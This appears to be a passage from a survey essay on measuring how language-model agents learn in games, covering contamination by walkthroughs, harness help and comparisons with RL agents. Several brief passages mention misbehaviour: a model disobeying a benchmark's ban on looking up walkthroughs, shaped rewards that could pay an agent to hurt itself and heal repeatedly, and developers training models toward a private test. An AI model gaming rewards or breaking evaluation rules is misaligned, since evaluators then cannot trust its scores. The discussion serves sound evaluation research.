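The researchers conclude that candidate programs come from the model's prior knowledge and the data determines which ones to keep. This fits Lava, where only 5 of 50 single guesses had the rules exactly right and the revisions produced usable programs. It fits Four Rooms less well, where 40 of 49 single guesses already had the rules right but still earned almost no reward. The researchers attribute this to the planner's limits. But the same planner won 80% of those games when it used a correct, hand-written program, so something besides the rules must have improved too. One possibility is the program's guess about how the game starts, which the check for correct rules left out.

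The programs show that the gain on Block was small both because the model's first guess was already good and because practice taught it little. The researchers had designed their own version of the game, in which a gripper at the end of a row stays where it is when told to move past it. The description didn't mention this rule, and none of the 780 recorded steps moved the gripper into the edge. In eight of ten runs, the model got the rule right before the real games began, most likely because it assumed it. In the other two, it assumed that the gripper reappears at the opposite end, and it never won.

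Real play didn't reliably correct the mistake. Three runs that began with the right rule switched to the wrong one after their first episode, and only one of them switched back. An agent can learn a rule from practice only if its practice includes a situation where the rule makes a difference.

This control has two further problems. A first program that crashed counted as a loss, so part of the apparent learning may have been debugging. The model had also seen the ten demonstrations before making its single guess, and the researchers had chosen them to cover the informative parts of each game, so the guess didn't reflect prior knowledge alone.

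DreamerV3, trained from scratch for 1,000 episodes, won no games on Lava, Unlock or Four Rooms. When it started with the same ten demonstrations as Pinductor in memory, it won 39%, 87% and 91% respectively, beating Pinductor on Unlock and Four Rooms. The paper's headline figure, that Pinductor is up to 330 times as efficient, compares 3 episodes with 1,000 and leaves out the demonstrations. Counting them for both agents gives 13 episodes against 1,010, a ratio of about 78.

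### The same network with random weights

The most direct control is to remove the pretraining and keep everything else the same. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model. The model learned from records of past Diplomacy games and Polymarket trades to predict what happens next. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players give secret orders that take effect at the same time, and Polymarket is a website where people bet on future events and the price of a bet moves as they trade. The experiment tested prediction, so the model received no rewards and chose no actions.

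One copy of the network started from its pretrained weights and another from random weights, and both trained on the same examples. After 20,000 examples, the pretrained copy predicted the whole next Diplomacy board correctly 59.7% of the time when given every player's orders, compared with 32.0% for the other copy. On Polymarket, the pretrained copy predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same with 66.1% accuracy. The copy that started from random weights needed 320,000 examples, about 16 times as many, to reach similar accuracy.

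That multiple, like steps to match, depends on the score at which one measures it. With 320,000 examples of its own, the pretrained copy reached 71.6% on Polymarket, a score the copy that started from random weights never reached. In the simpler phases of Diplomacy, where orders rarely affect each other, both copies reached 100% with 320,000 examples, so pretraining no longer mattered. In the movement phases, where armies collide and support one another, the gap between them grew with more data.

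This method requires no assumptions about what the model knows, but it measures everything that pretraining provides as a single amount. The copy that started from random weights had to learn to read the text format as well as play the game. In a test on two-player Diplomacy, it kept writing boards for seven players. A smaller network or a different kind of model might also learn faster from scratch. On Polymarket, a conventional method based on decision trees reached 68.8% with 25 hand-made features and 687,000 examples. The control is practical only for small models, since training a frontier model's network from random weights on a single task would be very expensive and would probably fail.

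Market outcomes that leaked into the pretraining data would also make pretraining look more valuable. The researchers checked for this in two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which they had tested without any further training, by giving each model a market's question and asking whether it knew the outcome. GPT-6-Luna said it did for 82% of the markets in the main test period and was right about 98% of those. It almost never claimed to know the outcome of markets that opened later. Its accuracy at predicting the next hour's price was no lower on the later markets, so knowing the final outcome doesn't seem to have helped much with this task.

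### Why a small gain can mislead

All of these methods treat improvement with practice as a sign of learning, so they can underrate an agent that practises badly but would learn well from better experience. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The agent has to try each machine often enough to find the best one, without wasting too many turns on the others.

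Suppose machine A has paid out in 5 of 10 pulls, and machine B paid nothing in its only pull. A greedy agent picks the machine with the best average so far, so it stays with A forever. If B really pays out 80% of the time, the agent missed the better machine because of one unlucky pull. A standard algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), avoids this by adding a bonus for machines it has rarely tried:

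value = average reward + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number on that machine. After these 11 pulls, A's value is 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19 and B's is 0 + 2.19 = 2.19, so UCB tries B again.

Schmied and colleagues identify three ways in which language models fail at such problems, including greediness and frequency bias. Frequency bias is the habit of repeating whichever action appears most often in the history, even when it earns little reward. They regard it as a by-product of pretraining, which teaches a model to continue the patterns in a text. In the 2025 version of *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model did not show frequency bias but was still greedy.

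They call the third failure the knowing-doing gap: a model can have the right knowledge and not act on it. To illustrate it, they asked the same Gemma model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the values for the machines it was choosing between, and then choose accordingly. Separating these steps shows whether a wrong choice comes from a wrong calculation or from ignoring a correct one. GPT-4 failed in a similar way when it planned to collect wood for a table that it knew required diamonds.

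The researchers reduced these problems by applying reinforcement learning to the models' own written reasoning, which made the models explore more and act more consistently on what they knew. A low gain from practice can therefore reflect habits that training can change, so it is risky to treat one model's low gain as a limit on language agents in general.

Learning during play is easier to isolate in games where prior knowledge can't help. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2025) tests open-weight models on four games from the SmartPlay collection, including rock paper scissors against an opponent that favours certain moves. The game shuffles these preferences, so a model can't have learned them from its training text, and a player who does better than chance must have noticed the pattern during the game.

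Llama 3 8B, a small model, made the best move about 17 times in 50 rounds, roughly as often as choosing at random would. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B made it 22 times, and people made it 43 times. Asking the larger model to reflect on its play after every move raised its result to 27. When it also kept a list of rules between games, saving changes that led to a better score, the median rose to 29, but single runs ranged from 15 to 30. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with a widely published solution, reflection reduced the number of disks the same model moved to the goal from two of three to one.

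Wong and colleagues found little evidence that the models could teach themselves, but they ran each setting only three times, and their strongest model dates from 2024. Newer models do better at some kinds of learning. When Six and colleagues changed only the model inside Pinductor, the win rate on Lava was 10% with Qwen3 14B, a small model from 2025, but 83% with Qwen 3.6 Plus and 87% with Claude Opus 4.7, both from 2026. Someone who tested only the small model would have concluded that the method hardly learns.

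Ni and colleagues' tests of GPT-6 models suggest that the ability to learn from a history is still uneven in late 2026. With no examples, GPT-6-Sol predicted 40.5% of the Diplomacy boards correctly and GPT-6-Luna 29.1%. When the prompt also contained the three previous phases, with every order and its result, GPT-6-Sol rose to 53.3% and GPT-6-Luna fell to 27.8%. Both ran at a low reasoning setting, so these figures may understate what they can do. Even with the history, GPT-6-Sol did worse than the tiny Qwen model did after training on 20,000 examples, and only slightly better than a simple program (51.1%) that carries out every order as written and ignores most conflicts.

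## Walkthroughs, manuals and other leaked solutions

GPT-6-Luna knew how most of the Polymarket bets had ended, but this hardly helped it predict the next hour's price. If the task had been to predict the final outcome, the same knowledge would have solved it. How much leaked information helps a model depends on what the model has read and what the test requires.

Three kinds of knowledge can help in a game. General knowledge applies to many games, for example that keys open doors. Game knowledge covers the rules, objects and dangers of one game, for example that a Crafter player needs a table to make a pickaxe. A solution is a list of moves for one test, or a map that makes the moves obvious. A solution is always leakage. Game knowledge is leakage if the test should measure how well an agent works out the rules, so it mattered that SPRING was given the Crafter paper.

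### Why a walkthrough solves some games and not others

The invented key-and-door game has a single map and no chance events, so a model that remembers the 11 moves wins without looking at the map. Its weights already contain the whole solution, so Chollet's P is 1.

Now suppose a program draws a new map for each episode, keeping the two rooms but placing everything else at random. The agent and the key can start on any two of the left room's 12 squares, the door can be in any of four rows, and the goal can be on any of the right room's 12 squares. That makes 12 × 11 × 4 × 12 = 6,336 maps, and the memorised moves fail on nearly all of them. The strategy of fetching the key, opening the door and walking to the goal still works, but a language model can get that from general knowledge.

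NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, builds a new dungeon for every game. A player can learn from a guide that hitting a monster called a floating eye causes paralysis, which is often fatal, but not where the next staircase is. NetHack is part of BALROG, a set of games for testing language models. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, models play each task between 5 and 25 times with different random seeds. Remembering a route therefore doesn't help, but a model that has read about NetHack still starts with far more knowledge of the game than an RL agent trained from scratch.

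Random generation protects a test only if the seeds vary. *TALES* (2025), a set of text games for language models, uses one default seed for each game, so the same commands should produce the same events in every run, and a list of commands that won once should win again.

An RL agent can also memorise a fixed game. After 300,000 steps on the single key-and-door map, its network contains something like a walkthrough, which it learned from those steps. A language agent that has read the solution needs no environment steps to learn it, so comparing step counts would make it look like a faster learner.

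### How solutions reach an agent

Training data is the largest source of leaked solutions and the hardest to inspect. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill acknowledge that most of their 19 environments are public and probably appear in the training data. In Point Maze, where a program has to steer a ball through a maze, one of their model's programs used a layout copied from public documentation, whereas an RL agent has to discover the walls by running into them.

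Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found the copied map in an audit, using a language model to help search the programs for public solutions and privileged information. The method still did as well as the best RL agents on the custom maze that replaced the original, so it didn't need the map.

An audit of this kind would probably miss a copied method, though it can find a copied map. On the robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, the model wrote proportional controllers, which push harder the further the hand is from its target. Meta-World's public code includes hand-written programs for its tasks that work the same way. The model may have derived this textbook method independently or reproduced memorized public code, and a search for copied passages is unlikely to show which.

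Researchers can also put a manual in the prompt. In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested language models on small arcade-style games. They gave the models the rules in English at every step, for instance that touching a key removes it and gives it to the player. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, won 50% of its games of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. An agent trained with PPO won 12%, but it had to learn the rules from its rewards.

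A manual doesn't guarantee good play. The research group Epoch AI tested models from 2026 on Earthborne Rangers, a card game that takes people 2–4 hours to play through. The models received the rulebook, the map and a database of all the cards. These materials described the game, but the models still had to make the hard decisions themselves. They played 10 or 30 times and could take notes. Their scores didn't improve with practice and stayed far below those of human experts, who averaged about 20 points out of 21.

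An agent that can search the web can look up the solution during the test. The prompt of *jy-crpg-bench*, a long role-playing game for language models, forbids going online for walkthroughs or code and reading other conversations, which could contain notes from earlier attempts. Because a model can disobey these rules, it is safer to remove internet access, as Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill did, though the model may still have read the solution in training.

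The people who write the harness can also pass on solutions. In the number puzzle 2048, the player slides tiles around a grid and merges equal ones. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a set of six well-known games for language models, includes a 2048 prompt with advice to keep the highest tile in a corner and arrange the others in a descending zigzag. New tiles appear at random, so this advice is a general strategy and not a fixed sequence of moves, but an RL agent has to find that strategy through practice.

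Harness writers may also give away a solution without meaning to. According to the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, no model had finished a home-made dungeon until its designer made "a couple of tweaks" to the harness one evening. Claude Opus 5 then finished it overnight. The harness made the model write down hypotheses and keep a map of causes and effects, which would be useful in many games. But a designer who knows the answer and watches an agent get stuck can easily add the one tool it needs. Ruling that out would require testing the finished harness on a dungeon its designer had never seen.

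### Text adventures

Text adventures are useful for studying leakage because the player types commands to solve puzzles whose solutions rarely change. The most famous, Zork, dates from 1977, and Infocom sold it from 1980. Fans have published complete walkthroughs for decades. Jericho, the software that researchers commonly use to connect programs to these games, includes walkthroughs for many of them in its public code.

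A language model can know about a game without having memorised its solution. *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023) tested an early ChatGPT on Zork. The model described the game well, but when asked for a walkthrough, it invented scenes that contradicted its own description. Two years later, in *TALES*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a grue, a monster that attacks Zork players in the dark, although nothing in the game so far had mentioned one. It correctly concluded that its lantern should protect it. This is evidence that the model knew about the game, but not that it could remember a route to the end.

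*Playing With AI* (2026) found that chat models completed about 10% of Zork on average, and took the low score as a sign of little or no leakage. The score does show that the models couldn't follow a complete walkthrough, but it doesn't rule out partial help. People quote the opening of Zork most often, and remembering only that part might get a model about as far. The study had no human baseline and ran each setting five times, so it isn't clear how good 10% is.

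*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how much hints help language models in 25 Infocom games that can take people more than 30 hours each. Each model played once without help and once with Infocom's official hint booklets, called InvisiClues, in its prompt. The booklets give staged, often cryptic hints rather than walkthroughs, and the model has to work out which hint fits its situation. Runs lasted at most 500 steps, and the score is the percentage of a game's essential checkpoints that the model reached, averaged over the games.

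| Model | Without hints | With hints | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 57.2% | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 37.4 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 8.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0% | 18.1% | 6.1 |

These models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better in both conditions. The large gains suggest that the stronger models hadn't memorised usable solutions, because hints would have helped them little if they had. They may still have memorised parts of some games.

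The gains also show how much a leak could distort a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini score less than a point apart without hints, but 28 points apart with them. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had learned the booklets' contents during training and Grok 3 mini hadn't, their scores without hints would show a large gap, even though the two models are about equally good at solving these puzzles unaided.

Weaker models gained much less from the same booklets. To use a hint, a player must know where they are and what they are carrying. The models often lost track of this as the record of play grew past 100,000 tokens, so they could have the solution and still lose. In Wishbringer, most of them climbed a cliff and couldn't get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions in their own history.

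### Pokémon and its little-known double

A second way to estimate the effect of leakage is to compare a famous game with an obscure one of the same type. *SpeedrunBench* pairs Pokémon Blue with Tuxemon, an open-source game about collecting and battling monsters that has far fewer pages written about it. As in the SuperTux test, the agents started from a working run and had 200 turns to make it faster. Nine agents worked on Pokémon and 11 on Tuxemon. They never saw the screen, so remembering a map of the Pokémon world could have helped a lot.

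On Pokémon, the best agent, Kimi K3, reached the first badge 24.4% faster than the starting run. On Tuxemon, the best improvement was 5.9%, by GLM 5.3, which was not among the nine agents on Pokémon. Four of the 11 agents on Tuxemon never reached the first gym. The researchers infer that popular games are in the training data.

The gap between 24.4% and 5.9% is weak evidence for this, because Tuxemon seems harder to speed up and the two starting runs differed. The Pokémon run came from Claude Opus 5 and included two blackouts, in which the player loses a battle and returns to an earlier place to recover. Kimi K3's big improvement came from avoiding one of them, an obvious mistake that takes little knowledge of Pokémon to remove. The Tuxemon run was a scripted route of 105,400 frames and may have contained less waste.

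Kimi K3 cut the Pokémon run to about 121,000 frames, which closed about a third of the gap to the human record. Tuxemon has no comparable record, so it is also unclear whether the 5.9% improvement there is a small or large share of what was possible.

The change in ranking is better evidence, since a harder game should slow all the agents without changing their order much. Kimi K3 came first on Pokémon but made no improvement on Tuxemon, while Inkling-Small rose from last of nine agents to third of 11. But luck can also reorder agents, since avoiding a single blackout can decide first place.

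A control without prior knowledge would help to separate difficulty from leakage. Let L be the language agent's improvement and C the improvement of a control agent, such as an RL agent trained from scratch. Then

leakage effect ≈ (L on famous game − L on obscure game) − (C on famous game − C on obscure game)

Difficulty affects both agents, but leakage affects only the language agent. With the best agent on each game, the first bracket is 24.4 − 5.9 = 18.5 points. *SpeedrunBench* had no control agent, but if one had improved the same two runs by, for example, 20% and 6%, the second bracket would be 14 points, leaving only 4.5 points for leakage. The formula assumes that a harder game lowers both agents' scores by the same number of points, which is only roughly true.

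### Signs of memory during play

A model's output sometimes shows what was in its training data. The best-known case comes from the puzzles that Chollet designed before *ARC-AGI-3*. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People see the grids in colour, but the harness sends them to a language model as numbers from 0 to 9. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's slower reasoning mode, correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle, although the prompt had mentioned neither colours nor the name of the test.

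Knowing that 3 is green doesn't help solve a puzzle, so the colours are only a sign that the model had seen a lot of ARC material. The organisers keep the tasks used for official scores off the web, but Chollet and colleagues argue that this no longer gives enough protection, because the private tasks resemble the public ones too closely. They can't tell whether the overfitting was deliberate, or how many points it added.

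*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could prepare for such a test without seeing it. A model invents puzzles like the public ones and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times covers most kinds of puzzle that could appear. The key-and-door game with random maps has the same weakness on a tiny scale, because a developer could solve all 6,336 maps within seconds and add the solutions to the training data. The agent would then have practised on the whole test, even though its environment steps during the test would be zero.

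Remembered game knowledge can also hurt an agent. *SpeedrunBench* recounts, from a developer's blog, that Gemini 2.5 Pro expected to need tea at a point in Pokémon where the game requires soda. In the original games, thirsty guards let the player through in return for a drink from a vending machine, but in the later remakes they want tea. The model had apparently mixed up the two versions and went after an item that didn't exist in the one it was playing. An RL agent trained from scratch would not have had this expectation, although it would be very unlikely to get that far.

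### How researchers look for leaks

The simplest check for leaked solutions is to ask a model about the game before it plays. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a set of adventure games that agents play by controlling the screen, asked ten questions about specific situations, using one game from each subgenre. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no knowledge of the games. GPT-4o showed signs of contamination (leakage through training data) in three of its ten answers. In one case it gave the correct action but failed to carry it out when it played, and it played worse overall than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

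A ten-question quiz can easily miss a leak. If a model has memorised 10% of what such questions could cover, the chance that ten random questions all miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A quiz can also suggest a leak where there is none, because a model may guess the right answer from the way adventure games usually work.

*lmgame-Bench* tests whether models have memorized the script of Ace Attorney, a courtroom game whose fixed script fans have copied onto the web. The researchers asked models to write out the evidence and cross-examinations of the first two cases from memory. They then compared each result with the real script, using a program that scores texts with the same meaning near 1. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.86 and 0.90. The real scripts of the two cases score 0.60 against each other, so o3 had clearly remembered a good deal.

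Across 11 models, those that reproduced the scripts more closely also did better in the game, with a correlation of 0.77. Memory may not have caused the better play, since stronger models may be better at both remembering and reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 reproduced the scripts about equally well, at 0.83 on average, but Sonnet scored 6 points in the game and o1 scored 26.

The researchers then replaced the names of people and objects with labels such as "Evidence A", paraphrased the story, told the models to forget what they knew about the game, and required detailed reasoning. Among the six models they retested, the correlation between memory and rank fell from 0.94 to 0.70. They report that the correlation disappeared, but their data don't establish this. With only six models, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, so 0.70 falls short. The 95% range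 for the true value runs from about −0.26 to 0.96, which includes both no relationship and a nearly perfect one.

The new ranking also matched the quality of the models' reasoning, but o3, one of the ranked models, judged that quality. Because all the changes were made at once, it is unclear whether the new names or the instruction to reason made the difference.

They also tested six models on Super Mario Bros. by asking them to put ten shuffled screens from the opening of the first level in order. The best model got about 31% right, against 9% for random guessing. The correlation between success at this task and rank in the game was 0.71, and they concluded that visual memory wasn't a major factor. Again, six models are too few to show that. The task is also an indirect test of memory, since a model can order the screens by noticing that Mario moves to the right.

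Altering a game may also make it harder, and a model may still recognise the game. These weaknesses appeared with Mars and the relabelled MiniGrid games.

### Tests without a published solution

Researchers can try to use games that have no published solution instead of detecting leaks. VideoGameBench, a benchmark of 1990s video games, keeps three of its ten titles secret. This stops developers from building a harness around those three games, but it doesn't remove them from the training data, because they are commercial titles that people have been writing about for 30 years. Once a model is playing one of them, the secrecy only keeps outsiders from knowing which walkthroughs to look for.

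A secret test also becomes less secure with use, because organisers usually have to send it to a company's servers to test that company's model. Chollet and colleagues therefore keep 120 puzzles for testing commercial models, which they call "semi-private" because they see some risk of the puzzles leaking. They keep another 120 fully private for their competition, where entries run on the organisers' side.

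*GVGAI-LLM* is built on a language in which a whole game is a short text file, so people can quickly write new games, which could prevent leakage. The published tests, however, used 118 existing games, including versions of Sokoban and Zelda. Leakage probably made little difference to the results, because GPT-4o mini, the only model tested on all 118 games, won just 10% of the time. It would matter for a model that won most of them.

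Generated games have no published solutions, but anyone with the generator can produce unlimited practice material. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's NoiseWorld grids were new when they tested their model. Now that their code is public, a later model could have trained on thousands of similar grids. For this reason, *ARC-AGI-3* uses private games that differ in kind from the public ones.

### People use guides too

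Criticising a language model for having read game solutions may seem unfair, because people also learn from them. Infocom sold hint booklets to players who got stuck, two researchers learned Frostbite from two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and speedrunners routinely copy one another's techniques.

Using a guide is legitimate, but it changes what the score measures, so a model that has used one should be compared with people or agents given the same help. Reading Frostbite's manual raised people's average score in their first episode about fivefold. Published human scores often come from people who had no guide, and nobody knows how many guides the model had read.

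A guide in the prompt is much easier to account for than one in the training data, because researchers can read it, give it to another agent or to human players, and remove it to measure its effect, as Phan and colleagues did. They cannot remove a walkthrough from GPT-5's weights to run the same test.

An RL agent trained from scratch can't read a guide. If a language agent beats it by following one, this shows that reading can replace practice. That ability is useful to engineers, since most machines come with a manual, but few warehouse jobs come with a step-by-step solution. For those jobs, a score on a game like NetHack, where guides give only strategy, is probably more informative than a score on Zork, where walkthroughs list the exact moves.

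## Interfaces, tools and hand-written help

A guide gives an agent information, while a harness can also do part of the playing. The harness can read object positions from the game's memory, find a route, or carry out a long task in response to a single command. Two agents with different harnesses can therefore face very different problems in the same game.

### How one game becomes two tasks

Suppose the RL agent sees the key-and-door game as an 84×84 greyscale image, a common format in Atari research. Each image contains 7,056 brightness values, and the agent has to learn from its rewards which of them form the key. The language agent's harness reads the game's memory and writes "key: two rows down, one column right", so the language agent doesn't have to learn to recognise the key from pixels.

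The actions can differ too. Suppose the harness includes a path-finder and offers five commands: go to the key, go to the door, go to the goal, pick up, and open. The shortest solution is then five commands instead of 11 moves, and the chance of playing it at random rises from about one in 40 million to one in 3,125. An agent that keeps choosing commands at random finishes after 30 on average, assuming that "go to" does nothing when no route is open or when the agent already holds the object.

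An RL agent with these commands would usually reach the reward in its first episode and learn the game quickly. Without them it might need 300,000 steps, and a comparison with the language agent would partly measure the effect of the path-finder. Step counts would not be comparable either, because the five commands take 11 moves.

Harnesses often add more help, such as a map of places the agent hasn't visited, notes that preserve information from hours earlier, and a separate model that checks whether a task is finished. Slow reasoning does no harm if the game waits for the model, but if the game keeps running, the answer may come too late.

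*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 12 popular video games through interfaces of this kind. In Super Mario, the harness lists the positions and sizes of obstacles and enemies, Mario runs to the right automatically, and the model only chooses how high he jumps. An RL agent that plays from the screen with the full controller has to learn to run, stop and recognise a pit. *Orak* also found that giving the models screenshots often made them play worse.

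### Minecraft: from mouse and keyboard to "find a diamond"

Minecraft has the widest range of interfaces. Researchers have long used the task of getting a diamond, starting with nothing, as a standard challenge. The player has to collect wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, dig stone for a better pickaxe, find and smelt iron for a third, and then find a diamond deep underground.

OpenAI's agent in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) played Minecraft through the same interface as a person. It chose mouse movements and key presses 20 times a second and dragged items into crafting slots with the cursor. A proficient human needs over 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to make a diamond tool this way. VPT learned from videos of people playing before it practised by reinforcement learning, so it wasn't trained from scratch.

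*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which *Nature* published in 2025, presents DreamerV3 as the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. DreamerV3's interface was easier than VPT's, because a single command crafted an item and blocks broke much faster than normal. It still needed nearly 30 million steps, or about 17 days of play at 20 steps a second.

Two language agents released in May 2023 had far more powerful commands. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023), GPT-4 wrote JavaScript programs that controlled the player through a library called Mineflayer. One ready-made function mined a given number of blocks of a named type within 32 blocks of the player, and another walked the player to given coordinates. GPT-4 received lists of the player's possessions, nearby creatures and nearby blocks, but no image of the screen. The block list was based on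 distance, so it could include ore behind solid rock, which a human player would have to dig to find.

When a program failed, Voyager had GPT-4 read the error message and try again, up to four times. It saved working programs in a library for later use. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs, after 102 rounds of prompting. Each round can cover hundreds of key presses, so this number isn't comparable to DreamerV3's 30 million steps. Wang, Xie and colleagues compared Voyager only with other language agents. They wrote that comparing it with agents that play from pixels would not be "an apple-to-apple comparison".

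*Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did make that comparison. Its agent, GITM, uses GPT-3.5 to choose among nine kinds of command, each with a hand-written script. "Explore" searches the surface one area at a time, or digs tunnels underground, until the wanted object comes into view. "Approach" finds a path to it. The scripts sense the world through simulated laser rays that identify what they hit, not through the screen image. The harness also gives the model passages from a Minecraft wiki, with facts such as diamonds being common at levels 10 to 12. The table uses Zhu and colleagues' figures for VPT and DreamerV3.

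| Agent | Input | Actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | the screen | mouse and keyboard | a diamond in 20% of 20-minute games |
| DreamerV3 | the screen, inventory and health | basic moves, one-command crafting, fast digging | a diamond in 0.01% of 30-minute games |
| Voyager | lists in text | programs that call ready-made functions | a diamond tool in 1 of 3 runs |
| GITM | text from sensors and the wiki | nine kinds of scripted command | a diamond in 67.5% of 10-minute games |

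GITM had the shortest time limit, so the gap in success rates isn't due to longer games. Zhu and colleagues report that it needed less than a ten-thousandth as many environment steps as earlier methods, and conclude that RL may be inefficient in Minecraft. But the scripts do much of the work in GITM's games. An RL agent with the same commands wouldn't have to learn to walk around a tree or aim at a block, and an agent like DreamerV3 spends much of its early practice learning such skills.

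Zhu and colleagues removed parts of GITM to see what each contributed, playing 40 games with each version. Without goal decomposition, feedback, the wiki or memory, GPT-3.5 made a crafting table in 57.5% of games but never got a diamond. It still found no diamonds when the goal was broken into sub-goals. It found one in 5% of games with feedback on failed actions, 35% with the wiki, and 67.5% with a memory of its own successful plans. Every version kept the scripts, and no RL agent received them, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap between GITM and VPT or DreamerV3 comes from the language model.

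The scripts made GITM flexible. It obtained each of the 262 items in the test at least once, though without a time limit. Zhu and colleagues credit VPT with 15 items and DreamerV3 with 13, but both had trained to get diamonds. An engineer who needs an agent to get many different items would care about this result and might not mind that people wrote the scripts.

DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, got diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it learned from recorded play and then practised inside its own model of the game. Its environment step count is zero, like SPRING's in Crafter, but the recordings contain a great deal of other players' experience.

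### Pokémon: whole games on different harnesses

In 2025 language models began to finish Pokémon games. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) lists several results. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in about 406 hours, GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, and an earlier Claude model played a small section of a game in 35,000 actions. These figures use different units, and the projects don't define a step in the same way.

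The harnesses also differed. Gemini's supplied object positions, marked walkable squares, and included a notepad, map markers and a path-finding agent. It also let the model write its own tools. Claude's provided a path-finder and files for notes, while GPT-5's let the model build its own small map. All three paused the game while the model was thinking, so Gemini's 406 hours include its thinking time.

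In *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), RL agents got a different kind of help, in the form of extra rewards for moving around the map. They completed only an initial part of the game, although Karten and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that RL can complete Pokémon Red. The paper warns that later obstacles, such as trees that the player must cut down, may need further specially designed rewards.

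Karten and colleagues organised a competition in the second half of 2025 to make results comparable. It had one contest for battles and another for speed.

### Battles: specialists ahead

Battles leave less room for differences in interface. On each turn a player chooses one of about nine actions, and the simulator can supply the state as text or numbers. Battles are hard because of chance and because the opponent's team is partly hidden.

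The final tournaments, which used two sets of rules, had sixteen places. Thirteen went to teams that had extended the organisers' RL agents, two to a search program called FoulPlay, one to an independently built RL agent, and none to a language agent.

These specialists had plenty of prior knowledge. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) introduced the organisers' RL system, which learned from millions of battles between people before training further on battles between agents. The published data contain about 4 million human and 18 million artificial battles. FoulPlay predicts hidden parts of the opponent's team from statistics on what people usually choose. Neither is an RL agent trained from scratch, so the tournament compared a pretrained generalist with specialists built on data from this one game.

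Time limits also hurt the language agents, which often ran short of time, switched to simpler methods or lost outright. The organisers have since added a ranking with almost unlimited thinking time, but they still describe the specialists' lead as large.

### The race to the first gym

The speed contest covered the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the defeat of the first gym leader. The game kept running while agents were thinking. Six of the 22 teams finished.

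| Player | Approach | Time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | | 18 min | |
| Heatz | scripts by a language model, then a trained network | 40 min | 1,608 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | PPO with shaped rewards | 1 h 15 min | |
| Average human player | | 1 h 22 min | |
| Anthonys | language agent with a path-finder | 1 h 29 min | |
| Deepest | language agent with a guidebook | 2 h 4 min | 649 |
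| Organisers' harness with Gemini 3 Flash | language agent with several sub-agents | about 2 h 24 min | |

RL methods took the first two places, but the winner also used a language model, which divided the route into sub-goals and wrote a program for each, revising it until it worked. A DQN agent then learned from successful runs of these programs. At first it also followed the programs' moves 10% of the time, and this share shrank to zero. The network became faster than the programs because it found shorter routes and skipped unnecessary battles. Without the programs, it would have had to find the whole route by trial and error.

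The ranking also depends on whether agents are compared by time or by steps, where a step is one turn in which the agent sends one or more button presses. Deepest took about 11.5 seconds per step and Heatz about 1.5. If the game had paused between actions, as it did for Gemini's 406-hour run, a ranking by steps would have put Deepest first.

Karten and colleagues report that no frontier model made real progress without a harness. The completion rate was effectively 0%, and models walked in circles, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. General-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI had a map and a path-finder but lost track of what they had already done. The same models finished the route inside the organisers' harness. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may need less help.

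Some teams gave their agents knowledge of the game. Deepest wrote a guidebook covering where to meet the rival, which first Pokémon to choose against the gym leader, and what important buildings look like. Anthonys divided the route into seven phases, each with its own prompt. The organisers had removed wiki access from their own agent because it sometimes lowered performance, partly by supplying advice for a different version of the game.

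### Rewards are hand-written help too

The Hamburg team's agent had no guidebook, but its rewards gave it similar guidance. It got points for reaching milestones and new places, winning badges, earning money, healing, gaining levels and using attacks that do damage. It also received its exact coordinates and a list of 38 milestones and places, marked as reached or not.

Adding rewards to guide an agent towards the real goal is called reward shaping. It can change what the agent learns to want. A reward for healing, for example, could pay an agent to get hurt and heal repeatedly. One form of shaping avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state a number Φ for how promising it is, with Φ = 0 once the episode ends, and pays the agent at every step

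F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

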